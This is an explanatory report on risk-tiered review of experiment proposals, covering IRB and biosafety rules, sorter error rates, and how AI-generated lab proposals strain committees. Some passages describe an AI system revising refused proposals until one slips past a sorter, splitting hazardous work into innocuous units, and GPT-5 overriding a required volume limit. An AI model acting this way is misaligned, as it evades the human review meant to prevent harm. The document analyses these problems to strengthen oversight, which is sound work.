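# Risk-tiered review of machine-generated experiment proposals

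## How exempt, expedited and full review divide the work

Risk-tiered review rations the attention of the committees that decide whether experiments may go ahead. Proposals that could do little harm go to one reviewer or none, and the full committee spends its meetings on the rest. American universities and hospitals already handle research on human subjects this way. AI systems now write experiment proposals too, and in some laboratories carry them out, too fast for any committee to read every proposal.

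A review body is a committee or agency that can approve, change or refuse an experiment before it starts. In the US, the committee that reviews research on human subjects is called an institutional review board (IRB). IRBs were created in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers severely mistreated the people they studied. Parker (2016) explains in *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* that an IRB may not review a project in retrospect, so an investigator who skips review cannot get it later and may be unable to publish.

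The Common Rule, a regulation that US agencies share, governs most federally funded work of this kind. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board checks that a study keeps risks to its subjects low, and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge the study may yield. It also reviews consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects. A separate US committee, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), reviews laboratory work with biological hazards, including the organism or toxin, the containment, the facilities and the training of the staff.

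### The three tracks

Proposals that fit a listed low-risk category, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt. They need no committee approval, though someone may have to confirm that they fit the category.

On the expedited track, one reviewer or a small subgroup can approve a proposal on the committee's behalf. To qualify, a human-subjects study must be of a type that appears on a federal list and carry no more than "minimal risk", which HHS defines by comparison with the harms and discomforts of daily life or a routine examination. The expedited reviewer has all the committee's powers except the power to refuse a study, which only the full committee can do. This protects investigators from rejection by a single hostile reviewer, but it can leave subjects depending on one person to notice problems.

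In full review, the whole committee discusses the study and decides on it. An IRB must do this at a meeting where a majority of its members are present, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. Studies on this track normally need another review at least once a year, which expedited studies by default do not.

Virginia Commonwealth University's *IRB Review Level Comparison Chart* shows that in July 2018 about 40% of the university's active studies were exempt, 50% expedited and 10% full-board. One analyst handled each exempt or expedited study, while five to nine reviewers handled each full-board study. The chart lists the same wait for first comments, one to two weeks, on every track, so the lighter tracks saved reviewers' time more than they shortened that wait.

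Biosafety committees have had less freedom to divide their work. *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists delegated review, the biosafety term for expedited review, as something the current rules do not permit. The new policy proposed in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, would allow it for lower-risk work. The delegated reviewer could refer any case to the full institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and would have to notify it of every approval.

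Suppose a sleep researcher submits a study to an IRB in which adults fill in an anonymous online questionnaire about their bedtimes. An analyst checks that the study is only a survey and that nobody could trace an answer to a person, then confirms that it is exempt. The study then begins. Under expedited review, a reviewer would also have read the consent wording and found nothing to change. A full committee would have used part of a meeting to reach the same answer.

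The other study is a doubtful case. Its questionnaire records participants' names and asks about illegal stimulants, and the study also takes a finger-stick blood sample. The blood sample rules out the survey exemption and makes the study look like an expedited case, because CSUB's *3 Levels of IRB Review*, a guide from California State University, Bakersfield, uses finger-stick blood as an example for that track. But the same guide uses research on illegal behaviour as an example for full review, and here a list of named drug users poses a much greater risk than the finger stick. An expedited reviewer who sees this can judge the study to be above minimal risk, record the reason and refer it to the full committee. Such referrals are routine, and UTMB's *Levels of Review*, from the University of Texas Medical Branch, allows staff to reassess the review type at any time during the review. The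 committee might then approve the study on condition that the researcher never stores names with answers. If the reviewer had considered only the blood sample, the study would have gone ahead with names still attached to the answers.

### Counting the sorter's mistakes

The sorter is the person, set of rules or model that assigns a proposal to a track. A flag is the sorter's decision to send a proposal to full review. A false clearance occurs when a hazardous proposal goes to a track less thorough than it needs, as nearly happened with the drug questionnaire. Sending a harmless proposal to full review is a false flag. "Harmless" here means only that full review would have had no good reason to stop or change the proposal.

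The hazard rate is the share of proposals that full review should stop or change. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous proposals that the sorter flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. The invented counts below are for 1,000 proposals with a hazard rate of 2%.

| | Flagged for full review | Sent to a lighter track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 18 | 2 (false clearances) | 20 |
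| Harmless | 98 (false flags) | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%, and specificity is 882/980, also 90%. The committee's load falls from 1,000 cases to 116, of which 18 need its review. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a sorter that cleared every case would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20 that need review.

The share of flagged proposals that are real hazards depends heavily on the hazard rate. If hazards were ten times rarer, it would take 10,000 proposals to include 20 hazardous ones. The same sorter would again flag 18 of them, but it would also flag 998 safe proposals, so fewer than one flagged case in fifty would be a real hazard. False clearances are also hard to detect in practice. Nobody on the committee reads the 884 cleared proposals in the table, so the two false clearances look exactly like the 882 sound decisions until something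 goes wrong or someone audits the cleared proposals.

### Hazardous to whom

These rates are meaningful only once "hazard" has been defined, and review bodies serve at least three purposes that are easy to confuse. They protect the people who take part in a study. They also work to prevent laboratory accidents, which can infect staff or release an organism outside the lab. Finally, they guard against dangerous results, such as a more transmissible virus or a method that someone could use to cause harm.

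In a trial where volunteers receive a genetically modified respiratory virus as an experimental vaccine, an IRB would ask whether the volunteers understand the risk and whether it is reasonable. An IBC would ask whether they might shed the virus and whether the clinic can contain it. Neither would ask whether the modification had shown others how to make a more dangerous virus. HHS directs IRBs not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge when they assess risk, so IRB approval is not evidence that a study is safe from misuse.

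The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, sets up a separate process for research with dangerous results. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways. Investigators must do the first sorting by attesting in writing whether their own proposal might qualify. Possible cases go to a review entity at the institution, which must have at least five members expert in the life sciences. If a funder is seriously considering the proposal, it also goes to a single federal board. The ban covers purely computational work only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent.

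*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that tracking dangerous materials and restricting who may handle them reduces both accidents and misuse. It also describes accidents as frequent and usually of lower consequence, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. This difference is a reason not to use a single hazard score for both. A sorter tuned on common, modest harms will have seen few examples of rare, severe ones, so it could detect 90% of the proposals that risk a spill and almost none of those that risk misuse.

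In automated laboratories, checking whether an experiment will run is easily confused with checking whether it should be done. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA first tests the generated instrument code in a simulation, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample before anyone has loaded it but cannot show whether the experiment should be done at all. Turner concludes that screening for misuse needs a separate assessment of the proposed work.

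Risk-tiered review sorts proposals by hazard, not scientific merit, so a dull or redundant experiment that harms nobody belongs on the exempt track. Merit still has some bearing on review, because an IRB must weigh risks against the importance of the expected knowledge, and a badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing. But funders and laboratories are responsible for choosing the experiments most worth running. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for triage of the ideas that AI agents pursue, mainly by ranking them on informational yield, societal value, cost and feasibility. A proposal could rank first on those criteria and still be hazardous enough that a review body should stop it.

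### When a machine writes the proposal

A machine-generated proposal is a plan for an experiment that an AI system has written, with or without a person choosing the goal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts these systems by how much of the work they do. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step computational research but need not act on the physical world. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. An "AI Scientist" also forms hypotheses and revises them based on its results. An early example, the robot Adam, chose yeast experiments to discriminate between competing hypotheses, ran them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis from the data. A system like this proposes experiments in every cycle of its work, rather than occasionally, with a form and a deadline.

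Three differences from human proposals follow, and each one weakens something that committees have been able to take for granted.

Machine proposals take almost no effort to write. A human investigator spends days or weeks on a protocol and usually won't bother if the idea seems likely to fail review. That effort filters proposals before any committee sees them, although it isn't part of the written rules. Without this filter, volume rises, and the hazard rate may also change, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Many routine variations would lower it, while a system that searches widely with little ability to recognize hazards could raise it.

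Machine-generated proposals come in large families of near-copies. A self-driving laboratory may vary one temperature or concentration across hundreds of runs. If the sorter misjudges a feature that all the runs share, it misjudges them all, so false clearances come in batches. Human proposals repeat each other too, but an error about one rarely affects hundreds of others at once.

A machine can revise a proposal immediately after a refusal, and this ought to worry a designer more than any other difference from human applicants. Suppose a sorter has a sensitivity of 90%, and a system submits ten versions of one hazardous experiment. If the sorter's errors were independent, the chance of missing at least one version would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, errors on near-copies are not independent, and a sorter that recognises the versions as related may flag all ten. But a system can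 do better than chance if it learns from each refusal which wording or quantity triggered the flag. It can do this without any intention to deceive, since trying variations until one is accepted is ordinary optimisation. Sensitivity measured on single submissions is therefore a poor guide to how well a sorter handles repeated, revised ones.

Responsibility is also less clear. The July 2026 policy relies on a named investigator who signs an attestation and can lose federal funding for up to five years after failing to recognise and report dangerous work. Software can't be penalised this way. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, describes accountability as diffuse when agents act across institutions, and lists who answers for an autonomous decision as an open question. A person can be required to sign for the machine, but their signature means less if they are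 signing ten thousand proposals.

Machine-generated proposals can help a reviewer by stating every volume, reagent and step in a form that software can check, whereas human protocols often leave these details to habit. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that simulates each run beforehand and rejects those that would exceed safe limits on volume or clearance, or combine reagents that could react dangerously. Scientists can inspect a reconstruction of every run. But the laboratory runs these checks on its own work, so they lack the independence required in IRB review, where members with a conflicting interest may not take part.

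As of December 2026, no review body appears to operate a tiered system built for machine-generated proposals, and that year's policies barely address them. NIH's draft mentions AI in its definition of novel organisms, but assigns research to tiers by agent and procedure, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. The U.S. government has promised an interagency group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* finds that remotely accessible laboratories combined with capable models raise misuse concerns that current biosecurity policy does not address.

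There are only a few suggestions so far for reviewing machine-generated experiments. *Safe(r) self-driving labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes rating a laboratory's operations from 0 for harmless to 3 for high-risk, and flagging uncertain ratings. GovAI wants standards for self-driving laboratories that include conditions under which an experiment must halt for review. Turner quotes Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, as saying that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation. Nobody has yet reported error rates for any of these, so the evidence on how tiers perform still comes from committees that review proposals submitted by people.

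## Estimating the load and deciding what counts as one proposal

A review body's load is the number of proposals it receives multiplied by the time it spends on each, and both figures depend on what it counts as one proposal. A committee could require approval for every mixture a robot prepares, for every batch of mixtures, or once for a campaign that lasts months. Depending on that choice, the same experiments could require a hundred thousand proposals or only one.

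The load also depends on the stage at which the committee reviews proposals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI is pushing the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero while physical tests stay slow and expensive. The supply of robots and reagents limits the committee's load if it reviews only experiments that a laboratory is ready to run, but nothing limits the load if it reviews every idea.

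### One project, five possible counts

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) announced the results of a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells, by mixing the contents of broken-open cells with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The AI model GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots ran the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that the project made a standard fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best.

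The work took six months and six rounds of 32 to 146 plates each. A plate is a plastic tray, here with 384 small wells, and each held 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A committee could have counted any of the units below as one proposal.

| Unit of review | Number in six months | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single reaction | about 118,000 | one well of 20 microlitres |
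| Composition | 29,527 | four copies of one mixture |
| Plate | 480 | 78 compositions and the controls |
| Round | 6 | 32 to 146 plates |
| Campaign | 1 | everything, including changes that nobody had planned at the start |

OpenAI's announcement gives larger totals for the whole project, more than 36,000 compositions on 580 plates. The 29,527 compositions and 480 plates are only those that GPT-5 designed for the six rounds in 384-well format. Follow-up tests of the best mixtures on plates with larger wells probably explain part of the gap, but the paper does not itemise it. The counts for the six rounds also add up to 28,008 compositions, about 1,500 short of the stated 29,527. The announcement uses 36,000 once for unique compositions and once for reactions, although each composition normally filled four wells. These discrepancies don't affect the scientific result, but they would matter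 a good deal to a regulator who had set a limit on "experiments" without defining the word.

### What the software checked and what people decided

Before a design reached the robots, it had to pass a schema, a set of software rules for what a valid experiment looks like. The schema checked that the reagents were available, the volumes were permissible, and the plate had the right layout, replicates and controls. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as it needed. A committee reviewing only the designs selected to run would have had about half of them to read.

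None of these checks covered hazards. This project needed little more checking, because the DNA in every well encoded the same familiar test protein. But people had chosen that DNA and the schema did not examine it, so the same plate designs would have passed if someone had loaded DNA for a toxin instead.

Two of the 480 plates had errors that the schema should have caught, and the team discovered them only after running the plates. In one design, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the wells over their 20-microlitre limit. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. The team changed the schema to prevent the first error from recurring.

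People also decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use. In its notes, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested new reagents, more than 20 in all. The team asked it to rank them, bought those that were commercially available and added them for the third or fourth round. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so they were not added. Smith and colleagues give availability as the criterion and mention no hazard review. A review body should have paid more attention to this step than to any other in the project, since a new material can introduce a hazard that thousands of new proportions of existing materials probably would not.

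### 100,000 proposals and 500 full reviews

Suppose a review body receives 100,000 machine-generated proposals a year and can give 500 of them full review, perhaps ten at each of fifty meetings. A proposal here is a batch of about one plate that a laboratory would run without seeking further approval. The GPT-5 project ran 480 plates in six months, so about a hundred projects at that pace would produce 100,000 proposals a year. If every composition counted as a proposal, two projects would be enough to reach that number.

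The committee can review one proposal in 200. If 10% of proposals went to the full committee, as 10% of studies do at Virginia Commonwealth University, it would receive 10,000 cases, twenty times its capacity. If more than 0.5% of proposals were hazardous, even a perfect sorter would flag more than the committee could review.

A five-minute look at each of the other 99,500 proposals would take about 8,300 hours a year, or four people working full time. That is more than the 7,000 hours needed for 500 full reviews, with seven reviewers spending two hours each. So a system on this scale has to settle most cases with almost no human time, and the most direct way to do that is to approve many experiments at once. Just moving cases from the full committee to an expedited reviewer would still take too many hours.

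### What a pre-approved range has to specify

A pre-approved range is a set of materials, quantities and procedures that a committee approves in advance, so individual experiments within it need no new review. Drug manufacturers have a well-developed version called a design space. *Q. Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), a reposted set of questions and answers on drug-quality rules, explains that a manufacturer may adjust a formulation within its design space without a new submission. The FDA's pre-agreed change plans for medical devices work similarly.

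The Q12 guideline from ICH, an international council that harmonises drug rules, includes a powder-blending example with a range of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for blend speed and 15 to 25 minutes for blend time. In this example, changing the mixing principle needs prior approval, while making the batch more than ten times larger needs only a notification. FDA's reporting levels for such examples also include changes that a firm need not report. According to ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, the firm must still document those changes in its own quality system. Laboratories should likewise let experiments inside the range skip review but still keep a record of them.

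The same questions and answers state that ranges a manufacturer has tested one at a time do not make up a "design space", because such tests can miss interactions. Separate limits are also not enough for laboratory work, where combining safe ingredients can create a hazard, so the range has to specify which ingredients may be combined.

A quantity should be stated with its location. The operating limits for one research reactor, published by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), cap explosives at 5 pounds in the reactor building and at 25 milligrams when they are irradiated in the reactor pool.

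For the GPT-5 project, a workable range might have covered extract from one named strain of *E. coli*, one DNA template and a list of reagents, each with a maximum concentration and the substances it must not be mixed with. It would have fixed the volume at 20 microlitres a well, the incubation at 30°C for up to 30 hours, and the total at 500 plates in one laboratory. It would also have needed an expiry date and a named person responsible.

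An experiment leaves the range when it breaks any of these limits. It should also leave when a result contradicts the assumptions behind the approval, such as when a mixture within the limits gives off unexpected heat. A change to the proposer is harder to judge. In the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a recent paper on the same problem. This changed what the system was likely to try, though the reagent limits stayed the same. A committee that had relied on the system's narrow abilities when it set the range would want to know.

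On this reading the project would have needed about six decisions in six months:

- the original range;
- the first addition of new reagents;
- the second addition;
- a redesigned DNA template and a new way of preparing the extract, after the third round;
- follow-up tests by hand in larger tubes;
- a trial of one mixture on twelve other proteins.

The trial on other proteins would deserve the closest review, because each new protein has its own hazards. A hundred such projects would produce about 1,200 decisions a year instead of 100,000. That is still more than the committee's 500, but a small subgroup could handle most of them.

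A project that explores widely will leave its ranges more often than one that keeps adjusting a single recipe. Machines may stay close to what people have done before. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites a US analysis in which grant proposals written with AI were closer in content to previously funded ideas. If experiments follow the same pattern, ranges would cover a good share of them, though grant proposals are very different from laboratory protocols.

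Something also has to check every batch against its range, and this check is a sorting decision that can go wrong. The plate with overfilled wells broke a volume limit and ran anyway. One case is far too little to estimate a rate from, but if the rate were one in 480, about 200 of 100,000 batches would leave their range before anyone noticed.

### How splitting hides risk

Reviewing work in small units can make each unit look safer than the whole. If the limit is 25 milligrams of explosive per sample, fifty samples of 20 milligrams would all pass, even though together they contain a gram. A limit on the total amount in the room at any one time would catch this.

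Probabilities accumulate as well. If each composition in the GPT-5 project had carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of injuring someone, a reviewer could reasonably have cleared any one of them. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one injury across all 29,527 would have been 1 − 0.99999²⁹⁵²⁷, or about 26%, which no committee would knowingly accept for a cheaper test protein.

The hazard may also come from the order of the steps. A laboratory might ask in March to grow a bacterium, in April to test which drugs kill it, and in May to keep the survivors for further work. Each request is routine, but the sequence selects for drug resistance. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software divides work into small tasks that are easier to schedule and may send them to different laboratories.

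To link the pieces, each proposal would carry the name and goal of its campaign, and the review body would keep running totals and flag the batch that takes a total over its limit. Because proposers supply these labels themselves, they could reset the count by registering a second campaign. Totals for each material at each site are harder to evade, but they won't reveal a sequence spread over several sites.

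A unit can also be too large. A single approval to "optimise protein production" would have covered the new reagents, the new DNA and the twelve extra proteins without anyone looking at them. For a project like this one, it is probably best to approve the campaign together with its range, log every plate, and reconsider the approval between rounds, when people were changing the materials anyway.

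### Caps, signatures and automated checks

Besides sorting proposals into tracks, a review body could respond to a heavy load by accepting fewer of them for review. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (NIH, 2025) limits each principal investigator to six grant applications per calendar year. NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

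A cap takes little work to run and needs no judgement about content. NIH expected its limit to affect relatively few people. A cap also restores some of the effort that machine writing removes, because an investigator with six chances will think before using one. Its best feature for hazard review is that resubmissions count towards the six, so a system that keeps revising a refused experiment to get it passed would soon run out of attempts.

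A cap per person cannot limit the total. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round of its advisory councils. NIH had already received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round before the deadlines for small-business grants. To cope, it has most of its committees discuss only 30–35% of applications, down from the usual 50% or so.

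These figures do not prove that the cap failed, since the volume might have been higher without it, and they do not isolate the effect of AI. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a scientist who has sat on NIH panels, cites a fall in success rates from about 20% to 13% in fiscal 2025. The post attributes much of the fall to a change in how NIH pays for multi-year grants, and describes many well-scored but unfunded proposals being resubmitted.

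A cap on the number of experiment proposals per investigator would turn away harmless and hazardous work alike. If each investigator could submit six, the committee's 500 full reviews would serve 83 investigators. Those investigators would also have an incentive to pack thousands of runs into each proposal, which would bring back the problem of oversized proposals.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different baseline for cloud laboratories and IRBs, in which a person explicitly authorises every physical experiment that an AI system initiates and the laboratory logs it. No experiment could then skip human review just because a sorter had judged it harmless, someone would answer for each one, and auditors would get a complete record. One laboratory could certainly do this. The GPT-5 project ran about four plates per working day, which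 a scientist could read properly. Signing for each composition instead would have meant about 236 signatures a day, or one every two minutes.

Reviewing 100,000 plate-sized proposals a year would take the four full-time people calculated earlier, which a large institution could afford. Keeping them attentive would be harder. If one batch in a thousand were hazardous, a signer would approve about a thousand harmless ones between hazards. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, especially where submitters can easily expand their output. Its supporting figures come from academic publishing, including an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Someone who signs for a physical experiment has more to lose than an anonymous referee, so the decline may be slower in laboratories,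 but it would probably still happen.

Jimenez and colleagues offer their rule as a starting point and acknowledge that nobody has settled what an effective authorisation interface would look like in a working laboratory. The rule also leaves open what counts as one proposal. A single signature for a whole campaign is easy to obtain but may mean little. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objects that the people who set up an operation like AutoDNA are then out of the loop and cannot keep track of it.

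*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says that IRBs and their counterparts for animal research may have to handle many more AI-generated proposals. It suggests automating compliance checks for low-risk studies that follow a template and having people judge complex or sensitive protocols. The paper also assumes that human experts will always drive research on human subjects, so the extra load on IRBs would presumably come from investigators who submit machine-drafted protocols.

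Templates make checking easy because most of the text is fixed. Software only has to compare a few entries with permitted values, and it gives the same answer every time. Reviewers would no longer spend an hour on yet another near-identical anonymous questionnaire. Under the paper's scheme, code would void any protocol that lacked a record of where consent came from. But software can confirm that a consent record exists much more easily than it can tell whether participants understood what they agreed to.

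The paper reports no error rates for such checks. The checks would also have to settle almost all of the proposals. If templates settled 95% of the 100,000, the remaining 5,000 would still be ten times what the committee could review. In practice, this approach is a form of risk-tiered review in which software sorts the proposals and those on the exempt track get very little scrutiny.

A review body can combine all of these with tracks. It could limit resubmissions, require one signature for each pre-approved range, and let software confirm that templated studies are exempt. Tracks let a committee spend an afternoon on a modified virus and no time on a new salt concentration, which caps and signatures alone don't allow because they apply equally to every proposal. But someone has to describe the hazards in advance, well enough for a sorter to recognise them in a proposal that nobody on the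 committee has read.

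## Sorting by type of activity, as human-subjects review does

The Common Rule lists types of activity, such as surveys and taste tests, with conditions attached to each. The person who sorts a study checks whether it matches the list. They seldom have to judge from scratch how dangerous the study is, because the agencies that wrote the rule made most of that judgement when they drew up the list.

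The current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the regulation, has eight exempt categories.

| Category | Activity | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal teaching practices in ordinary educational settings | Unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of teachers |
| 2 | Educational tests, surveys, interviews, observation of public behaviour | Subjects not identifiable, or disclosure harmless, or limited IRB review |
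| 3 | Brief, harmless behavioural interventions with adults | Subjects agree beforehand, plus one of the conditions for category 2 |
| 4 | Reuse of data or specimens without consent | Publicly available, recorded without identities, or covered by certain privacy laws |
| 5 | Federal studies of public benefit programmes | The agency lists the study publicly before it starts |
| 6 | Taste tests and food-quality studies | Wholesome food, or ingredients within levels found safe |
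| 7 | Storing identifiable data or specimens for later research | Subjects' broad consent to future research, and limited IRB review |
| 8 | Research that uses identifiable data or specimens under such consent | Limited IRB review, and no plan to return individual results |

A study is exempt only if everything it does with its subjects falls within these categories. The drug questionnaire study described earlier was not exempt because it also took a finger-stick blood sample.

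Without the blood sample, that questionnaire could have qualified for exemption, even though its subjects were identifiable and disclosure could have harmed them. It would have needed limited IRB review, in which an IRB member checks only whether the study adequately protects privacy and confidentiality. A study that seems to need the full committee can therefore be exempt after one member reviews those protections.

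An activity that is normally exempt can lose its exemption because of who the subjects are. Surveys and interviews are not exempt when the subjects are children, although educational tests still are, as is observing public behaviour if the investigator takes no part. Category 3 covers adults only. Research on prisoners is exempt only if it aims at a wider population and includes prisoners incidentally. If the sleep researcher from the earlier example gave the same anonymous questionnaire to 16-year-olds, the study would need IRB review.

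### Minimal risk and the expedited list

The federal list for expedited review includes research on records, research on voice or video recordings, and surveys too sensitive for an exemption (Hancock College, 2016).

A listed study must still be minimal risk, which depends on both the probability and the size of the expected harm. The definition uses daily life as the standard but does not specify whose. Questions about a past assault might be mildly unpleasant for one subject and very distressing for another, so careful reviewers could disagree about whether asking them is minimal risk.

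Reviewers now default to the lighter track. VHA (2019), the health service of the Department of Veterans Affairs, explains in a summary of policy changes that activities on the list are presumed to be minimal risk and that an IRB must justify any finding to the contrary. This prevents needless full reviews, but because only moving a study up requires a written reason, a busy reviewer with a vague worry has a small incentive to let the study through. A system meant to catch rare hazards should probably make it at least as easy to flag a proposal as to clear it.

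### What the 2018 revision widened

The agencies spent seven years revising the Common Rule, from a first notice in 2011 to the final version in 2018. According to Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, the official aims were to protect subjects better and reduce unnecessary work for researchers. Lighter handling of low-risk studies was supposed to let IRBs concentrate on risky ones.

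The revision added categories 7 and 8, ended routine annual review for expedited studies, and widened the older categories. Under the earlier wording, which the hospital group UnityPoint reproduces, a survey lost its exemption if its answers were both identifiable and potentially damaging. Such surveys can now be exempt if they pass limited IRB review. Category 3, which used to deal mainly with tests and surveys of public officials, now covers the behavioural interventions in the table.

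At the VA, exempt studies rose from 6.1% of active protocols in 2016 to 21.9% in 2024. The share of audited protocols that needed continuing review fell from 83.2% to 46.9%. The revision clearly reduced the review load, but its effect on the protection of participants is harder to establish.

Tsan argues that protection got worse, partly because the share of required consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03% to 0.12%. But that share had already reached 0.11% in the audit year that ended in May 2018, before the revised rule took effect in January 2019, so the rule is a doubtful explanation for the rise. Serious, unexpected harms related to research showed no significant trend, but the audits found only 13 to 39 a year, too few to rule out a modest change in either direction.

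The categories may change again. In a critical blog post from September, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reports that HHS has put another revision of the Common Rule on the federal regulatory agenda.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

The regulations let each institution choose who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS guidance recommends that investigators not have authority to exempt their own studies independently, because they have a conflict of interest and often lack detailed knowledge of the rules. However, it allows an institution to use a checklist or web form of simple yes-or-no questions and let the researcher start work as soon as the form is filed, as long as the procedure produces correct determinations.

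UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) sets out a tool of this kind for categories 1 to 4. Under its long list of exceptions, researchers can't use it for studies of self-harm, illegal behaviour or other sensitive topics, for international research, or when a team member has a disclosable financial interest. They also can't use it for studies that specifically recruit pregnant women, although the federal exemptions cover them. These exceptions are easy to check and would have stopped the drug questionnaire at once.

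The procedure is contradictory, though. Studies that meet its definition of exempt are supposed to need no IRB review, yet that definition includes surveys that require limited IRB review. A person in the office would probably notice and ask for the missing review, but software that followed the text literally might not.

At the University of Virginia, an experienced staff member decides whether a study is exempt, and an IRB member is involved only when the study needs limited review. The Department of Veterans Affairs allows the IRB chair, an experienced IRB member or qualified staff to decide. An IRB can also give exempt studies a full expedited review. HHS accepts this as more than the rules require, in an older letter that is still in force on exemptions.

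A second person catches mistakes. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) reports an estimate by an IRB supervisor at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that about 10% of studies submitted as exempt don't qualify. Most of those are reviews of patients' charts. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director, blames confusing definitions rather than dishonesty. If investigators at that hospital could exempt their own studies without any safeguard, those studies would presumably go ahead without review.

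Checking takes time even after the determination. The University of Georgia's *Streamlined IRB process updates* (2026) describes how the university stopped requiring exempt studies to submit study-team changes and post-approval self-assessments. It expects this to save researchers and staff 700 hours in a year. There appears to be no published comparison of error rates between self-determination tools, staff and IRB members, so an institution choosing among them knows much more about the time it would save than about the errors it would risk.

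### Rechecking 313 protocols

The best direct evidence on sorting errors comes from Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020). In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, they rechecked 313 protocols that VA IRBs had approved. They used federal decision charts to determine the correct level of review for each protocol and compared it with the level the IRB had used. The numbers of disagreements below are calculated from their percentages.

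| Track the IRB used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols had needed IRB review, six on the expedited track and four by the full board. The other five disagreements were presumably projects that did not count as human-subjects research, because that is the only result left once exemption and IRB review are ruled out. Whether a project counts is the first question in the *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2016) from OHRP, the HHS office that oversees IRBs. Calling such a project exempt adds some paperwork but does not weaken anyone's protection.

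The three disagreements in full review must have involved too much scrutiny, since no heavier track exists. An IRB may send a study to the full board even when the rules would permit less. The seven on the expedited track could have involved too much or too little scrutiny, so at most 6% of expedited protocols received too little review.

Ten out of 60 is 16.7%, but the sample is small. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 28%. For the four that needed the full board, the estimate is 6.7% and the interval is 3% to 16%. Both intervals assume the protocols are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one or two IRBs made most of the mistakes.

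The 25 disagreements in 313 protocols also cannot be used as an error rate for the VA as a whole, because exempt protocols made up 19% of the sample but only about 6% of the VA's active protocols in the years before the revision. The revision changed the exempt categories, so the rate for new studies could be higher or lower.

Hall and colleagues compared protocols with rules, so their results don't show whether anyone was harmed. A protocol on the wrong track is not necessarily a false clearance, because the full board might have approved, unchanged, all four protocols that it should have reviewed but didn't. The study also covered only protocols that had gone through an IRB office, so it missed any research that investigators never submitted. Institutions still take misclassification seriously. A chart from the VA (2011) lists improper designation of research as exempt among its examples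 of serious noncompliance.

By contrast, the VA's routine audits between 2016 and 2018 covered about 10,900 protocols and, according to Tsan, found no non-exempt research conducted without IRB approval. If exempt studies had been audited in proportion to their numbers, and one in six had been wrongly exempted, auditors should have found about 110 such cases. The audits probably either left out exempt studies or accepted their exemptions without rechecking them. An institution that relied on the audits alone would have concluded that its sorting was almost perfect.

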